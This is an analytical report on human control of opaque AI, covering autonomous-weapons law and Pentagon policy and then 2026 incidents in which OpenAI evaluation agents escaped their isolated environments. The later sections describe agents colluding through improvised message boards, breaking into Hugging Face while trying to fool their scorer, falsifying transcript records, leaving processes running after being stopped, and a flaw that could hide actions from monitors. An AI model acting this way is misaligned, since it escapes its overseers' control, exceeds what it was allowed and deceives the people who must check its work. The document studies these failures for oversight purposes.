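People can answer one of these questions without the others. Tests might show that the weapon mistakes one bus in 10,000 for a missile launcher, even if nobody can explain why it mistook this one. An investigator might later find that a roof rack caused the error, but that would not have helped the commander before the launch.

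Responsibility for an autonomous weapon's errors depends mostly on people's decisions. If a commander sent a weapon over a bus station knowing that it often mistook buses for launchers, a court could blame her without an account of the network's weights. If careful tests had shown no sign of the problem, explaining it afterwards would not make her a criminal, although her state would still be responsible for what its forces did.

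The 2019 *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (ICRC) says that nobody can delegate moral responsibility to a machine. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* adds that what the user intends and what happens must be sufficiently closely connected, a requirement that resembles the tracing condition for meaningful human control. Opacity can weaken this connection by letting everyone involved claim that they could not have known what the weapon would do. A duty to test the weapon before using it would make that excuse harder to accept, even if nobody could explain the network.

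### At sea and in a town

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose one version looks for warships and another for tanks. Among the civilian ships or vehicles it examines, each version mistakes one in a hundred for a target, and nobody knows why.

A commander sends the first version over an empty stretch of sea for an hour. Patrol aircraft have found only two civilian ships there. If the errors are independent, the chance that the munition mistakes at least one of them for a warship is

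1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

She sends the second version over a town, where 300 civilian vehicles pass through the search area in an hour. The chance of at least one mistake is now

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The two networks are equally opaque and equally accurate. The commander made the first use much safer by choosing its location, and she could reduce the risk further by moving the search area away from the two ships. In the town, cutting the time from an hour to six minutes would reduce the number of vehicles to 30, but the chance of a mistake would still be 26%.

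Reducing the risk in the town to 2% for the full hour would require the munition to misidentify no more than about one vehicle in 15,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 45,000 vehicles without a mistake, in conditions like those of the town. Testing that many is feasible on a test range, but the range would not reproduce conditions such as an enemy hiding tanks under market awnings.

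Even if a munition identified every vehicle correctly, the commander could not be sure that an attack would be lawful. The munition might identify a tank parked outside a school. Whether attacking it is lawful depends partly on how many children are inside the school, which may change between the launch and the strike. She could not learn this number by understanding every weight in the network. She needs someone who can see the street and call off the attack, or a different weapon.

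This problem also exists at sea, on a smaller scale. A munition may be unable to distinguish a warship that has surrendered from one that is still fighting, and limiting the type of target doesn't help because both are warships. The measured error rate may also be wrong if the tests used European trawlers but the civilian ships in the area are wooden fishing boats. More tests could settle that question, and finding out which features the network uses might too. Limits on place, time and target type can replace this knowledge only when they keep civilians out of the weapon's reach.

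### States that oppose a treaty

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Reuters reporter Le Poidevin lists India and Turkey among the states with a similar view. Their position is reasonable, because the rules on distinction and proportionality already forbid an attack whose effects a commander cannot judge, however the weapon works. A ban on opaque weapons might also rule out a weapon that hits fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

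Turkey told UN talks, according to a transcript, that references to human control should not require direct control throughout a weapon's use. This is sensible for a system that intercepts incoming missiles, since a person may be too slow to approve each shot.

The main weakness of this position is that states disagree about what the existing rules require. One army might require 45,000 clean tests before using the munition in a town while another requires 500, and both could claim to comply with the law. The ICRC acknowledges this disagreement and uses it to argue for new rules.

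### Directive 3000.09

The United States has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that it classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

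The word "appropriate" allows different arrangements. An officer might approve every shot at a truck, but might only switch on and monitor a missile defence system. The United States has explained that human judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require anyone to control it manually.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems regulates opacity mostly through testing. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents. The weapon must keep its attacks within the intended time and area. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before use, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) describes.

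The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons added the department's ethical principles for AI, which require relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and to use auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An auditor can check which images a network was trained on and how it scored in tests, even if she can't explain why it selected a particular truck as a target. The directive therefore requires much more transparency about how a network is developed than about how it reaches its decisions.

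Pentagon policy has been changing in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

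In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. This definition is close to the ISO/IEC one and does not mention explanations. In late September, Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, relaying a Washington Post report, said that the Pentagon had not yet published the update.

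### Judgment when seconds count

If a ship's radar first detects six missiles 27 km away, approaching at 900 metres a second, they will arrive in 30 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to read why the defence system recommends firing at each one will have read only three of the six explanations when the missiles hit. Explanations might have been useful months earlier, when she was learning which objects the system misclassifies as missiles.

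Wood and Rebera think trained judgment and minimal knowledge of an opaque system's likely mistakes can together make up for some of what people don't know about it. Their default is still to avoid using such a system. They think a commander should first look for a more predictable system or a subordinate who can take over some of her work.

Wood and Rebera support sometimes deploying an opaque system because a commander who faces aircraft, ground forces and sabotage at once may become too tired or overloaded to decide well about any of them. She might then let the system intercept missiles and drones, and keep the decisions about attacks on people for herself. They accept that explanations can help her set the limits beforehand, but in the moment she has to rely on her training and on what she knows of the system and herself.

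This account fits military work better than a rule requiring someone to read an explanation before every shot. It also lets superiors withhold a system from a subordinate who is exhausted or reckless.

But a tired commander may be a poor judge of how tired she is. Wood and Rebera suggest that someone who has delegated correctly should end the day with almost no capacity for judgment left, but she would then have little left to use if the enemy attacked that night. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only where events are regular enough to learn from and where they find out whether they were right. An animal handler gets this feedback every day, but a commander whose munition strikes beyond radio range may never get it, so her confidence needs support from tests and records.

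### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to change the terms of use of its model Claude. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on weapons by saying that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, as quoted by WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

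The weapons part of the dispute was about Claude's reliability rather than whether anyone could explain its reasoning. Enough good tests could in principle resolve an objection based on reliability, but general-purpose models are hard to test even when no enemy is choosing some of their inputs.

The White House memorandum also calls for reliable AI, so the two sides disagreed less about the standard than about who decides whether a system meets it. The memorandum says that no company should be able to disable a system that American forces depend on or prevent its use. The military has a good reason for this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a defence system during an attack. But the rule also removes a check by the people who may know most about the model's failures. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves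 Unresolved*, also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

A model can affect a strike in ways that the line Anthropic drew does not cover. Segye Ilbo, citing the Washington Post, reported that American forces used the company's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing them all would have had 86 seconds for each, while a team of 20 could have spent almost half an hour on each. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as part of the weapon, along with the drone that carries the explosive.

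### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group spent the last three of those years drafting elements of a possible agreement.

The group's draft of early September 2026 still contained measures to make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep them. The final text, adopted by consensus on 5 September, omits these measures. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The Washington Post's sources said the two countries also removed a requirement that people review AI-chosen targets before an attack.

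The text still says that complying with the law requires human judgment and control, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. A commander therefore still has to predict what her weapon will do, but with less guidance on how reliable it must be. Removing the review of targets may matter more than removing explainability, because a reviewer, like the guard with her video, could notice the bus without knowing why the network selected it.

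In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported negotiations on an instrument. The convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC regretted this and repeated its call to ban unpredictable weapons, while the UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

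About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, although the United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty.

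## General-purpose agents

People who use general-purpose agents can seldom confine them to a setting where mistakes do little harm, as a commander can by sending a loitering munition over an empty stretch of sea. An agent with a web browser and an email account might book a flight in the morning and rewrite a hospital's payroll software in the afternoon. Nobody can list in advance the inputs it will meet or the actions it might take. In 2026, agents did several things nobody had asked for, including breaking into another company's systems, and the reports on these incidents indicate which parts of human control failed.

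### A scope without an edge

Rudin recommends replacing opaque models with ones that people can read, but nobody can write a short list of rules for a task such as organising someone's travel. Tools for interpreting a neural network show only part of its computation. An agent's work can also run to thousands of steps and involve several copies of a model.

Long tasks weaken the case for relying on tests. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong at each step. A one-step answer is fairly safe, but the chance that a task of 2,000 steps goes wrong is

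1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A tester has to run a whole task many times to measure how an agent behaves on it, and the result gives little evidence about other tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff using a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured, so the company paused access, built new tests and began to monitor whole runs. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic researchers argued in November that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations.

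Engineers can limit a self-driving car's behavior without understanding its model because they can define a collision. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a harder case. OpenAI's agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. Reading a public page and posting text are both ordinary actions, so a monitor that checked each action against a list of forbidden ones would probably have missed the problem. To catch it, a monitor would have to compare what the agents did with what they were asked to do.

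Regulators who grade systems by their use also have trouble with general-purpose agents, since one agent can fall into several risk classes in a day. The model behind the year's best-known incident had no use to grade, because OpenAI was still testing it and did not plan to release it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

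OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. The agents expected the program to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

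The limits failed first. OpenAI had tested the isolated environments the agents ran in, but those environments depended on software with flaws the company didn't know about.

Monitoring did not catch the break-in because OpenAI had not turned it on for these evaluations, although it monitored many training runs and most internal coding. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

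The response was slow as well. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this activity was, and they restarted the evaluations after making repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its own security alert three days later and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

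Lack of understanding played a more limited part. What the agents wrote was enough to show that something was wrong, without anyone decoding the network's weights. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, and another called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and declined to join. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Someone could have learned this at the time by observing the agents' behaviour.

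Why the model developed these habits is less clear. OpenAI thinks the communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. METR's agreement with the company did not cover the origins of the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had called in July for investigations of this question, preferably by independent researchers. A developer who repairs the isolation without finding the cause may train the next model to look for another way out.

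### Other failures in 2026

The remaining incidents were smaller, and their gaps lay in different places.

| Incident | What failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model in internal use | Tests did not predict its behaviour | OpenAI paused access |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Limits, monitoring and response | The agents' written reasoning was available afterwards |
| US government websites, summer | Limits, and probably monitoring | The agents appear to have obtained only public information |
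| Internet access by a research model, September | Limits, through a configuration error | OpenAI contained the incident and paused training |

OpenAI disclosed the government incidents only in late September, while it was still reviewing them, which suggests that nobody was following the agents closely in the summer. Condon also reports that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, claims that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

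METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. If that description is accurate, limits failed there as well. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

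### Seventy thousand messages

The ExploitGym agents sent their 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. If each took half a minute to read, five people would have to read day and night to keep up. METR's researchers also found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

The agents' full transcripts are far longer. METR had about 1,300 of them, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, a person reading 400 tokens a minute would need more than 50 working years to read them all.

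Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. An overseer of AI agents has one very good response, which is to stop them all. This works even against dangers nobody has listed, and stopping an evaluation seldom hurts anyone. But Ashby's regulator sees the disturbance before responding, whereas a lone reader at OpenAI would have seen about a fifth of the messages, so she would not have known when to stop the agents.

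OpenAI has since changed the burden of proof for severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At July's average rate, the agents would have sent about six more messages in 35 seconds and about 290 in half an hour. Most of the delay now comes from staff deciding whether to pause. OpenAI aims eventually to shut down severe cases automatically.

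Stopping the agents may not stop everything they have started. METR found that some had set up automatic processes that sent information back to the other agents after the agents themselves had finished. An agent stopped halfway through changing a payroll system might also leave it in a worse state than if the agent had been allowed to finish.

### Models that watch models

Another model can analyse transcripts when there are too many for people to read. METR's researchers used about $400,000 of computing, paid for by OpenAI, to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. They say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without this help.

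The analysis agents' help was not very reliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Others adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying and made malicious acts sound innocent. Together, the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had to accept much of it without checking.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that other copies misled the investigators about it. An overseer who cannot tell how an agent works may also be unable to tell how its monitor works, and the same problem applies to a third model that checks the monitor.

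Such monitors can still be useful despite this serious objection, because a monitor has a narrower job than an agent. Developers can test it on transcripts with known misbehaviour and give it no tools that could do harm. It can remain opaque if it catches enough misbehaviour and doesn't fail in the same cases as the agent. The second condition is doubtful when the monitor is a copy of the agent's model, since it may share the agent's blind spots.

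People can also check a sample of the monitor's work. Suppose an analysis agent reports 1,000 findings and a researcher verifies 60 picked at random. If all 60 are right, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the rest, or some 50 findings, are wrong. This check doesn't reveal what the agent failed to report. METR addressed part of that problem by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts that produced them. It concluded that its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

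A monitor also depends on accurate records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI nevertheless expects to depend more on models, and wrote in August that they would soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Before it resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found several routes, which OpenAI closed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does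 not rule out routes that take more effort, and the July agents had spent days on their attack. METR and Redwood separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published.

### Pauses and safety cases

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A second pause began in September and lasted 11 days. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this decision as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για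 την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and that Anthropic says the delay was unrelated to any incident.

Eleven days was enough time to repair software and cut research systems off from the internet, but hardly enough to find out why models look for ways around such barriers. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it says it depends heavily on containment during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning training that makes a model act as people intend.

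OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Several senior managers would review each document, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers would make the safety case during training, earlier than a carmaker, who presents one before the car goes on sale. The earlier timing makes sense after an incident in which an unreleased model did the damage. But the guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal.

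Safety cases can be hard to apply to agents because it can be hard to tell where the system's boundary lies. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. For a shuttle bus, they can draw the boundary around the vehicle and specify certain streets in daylight. For ExploitGym, an engineer would probably have drawn it around one agent and its isolated computer. The attack came from hundreds of agents acting together through a shared service, so a sound argument about each agent alone would have missed it. Long thinks such problems need new science before the engineering can work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier models as nascent.

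### Outsiders and regulators

The managers who would hold these vetoes all work for the company that wants the model. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It argues that outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

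METR's visit shows both the value of access and the problem with depending on an invitation. The researchers received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved incomplete. But the company set the dates and the questions in scope, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting judgments, though it stands by its conclusions. An examiner with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern.

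Because general-purpose models have no fixed use, the EU AI Act attaches some duties to the model itself. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the EU's code of practice for these models (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly covers models OpenAI has released, but it extends to some internal uses where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight, as happened in July.

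Britain has so far relied on persuasion to improve AI companies' practices. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee leading models, and that risks now emerge during development. AISI wants to help companies agree on better practices without imposing them.

In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass people, with higher limits as safeguards improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The company would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is

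exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower.

Perplexity is convenient because it doesn't depend on a list of tasks, but it is a poor guide to what an agent might do. InfoCom, relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The model used in the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the attacking agents used unusually large amounts of reasoning, so a threshold based on perplexity alone might not have singled them out. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

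### Narrower permissions or better understanding

The case for narrowing an agent's permissions is strong in ordinary work. Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its invoices and lets it draft payments, but a clerk must approve each payment and the agent can't send email or open web pages. Because the agent's actions are limited, the firm can test it on past invoices and list most of the ways it could go wrong, and the clerk can compare each payment with its invoice. The underlying model is as opaque as before, but the firm no longer needs to know what the model would do with a browser.

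These restrictions remove much of what makes the agent useful to the firm. For instance, the agent cannot ask a supplier about a missing invoice. Each request to give it more freedom will look reasonable, and after a year of granting them the firm may have a general-purpose agent again without anyone having decided to get one.

Those who would wait for better understanding can point to the ExploitGym agents. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to access the internet or contact one another, but those limits depended on software, and the models were good at finding flaws in software. The September incident required only a configuration error. OpenAI's leaders add that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

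One problem with waiting is that nobody has said how much understanding would be enough. Nanda doubts that reading a model's internals will ever give very high confidence, and a company that waits may fall behind one that doesn't. Some improvements also need no new science, only safeguards a company already has. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. However, a test built after one incident may not predict the next one.

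The disagreement is therefore sharpest over models that can find unknown flaws in their own containers. Narrow permissions and a careful clerk are probably enough for the firm with the invoices. A developer training one of these models also needs evidence of what it tends to attempt when a task proves impossible. OpenAI's training records already contained some of that evidence before July, in the rising rate of unauthorised messages.
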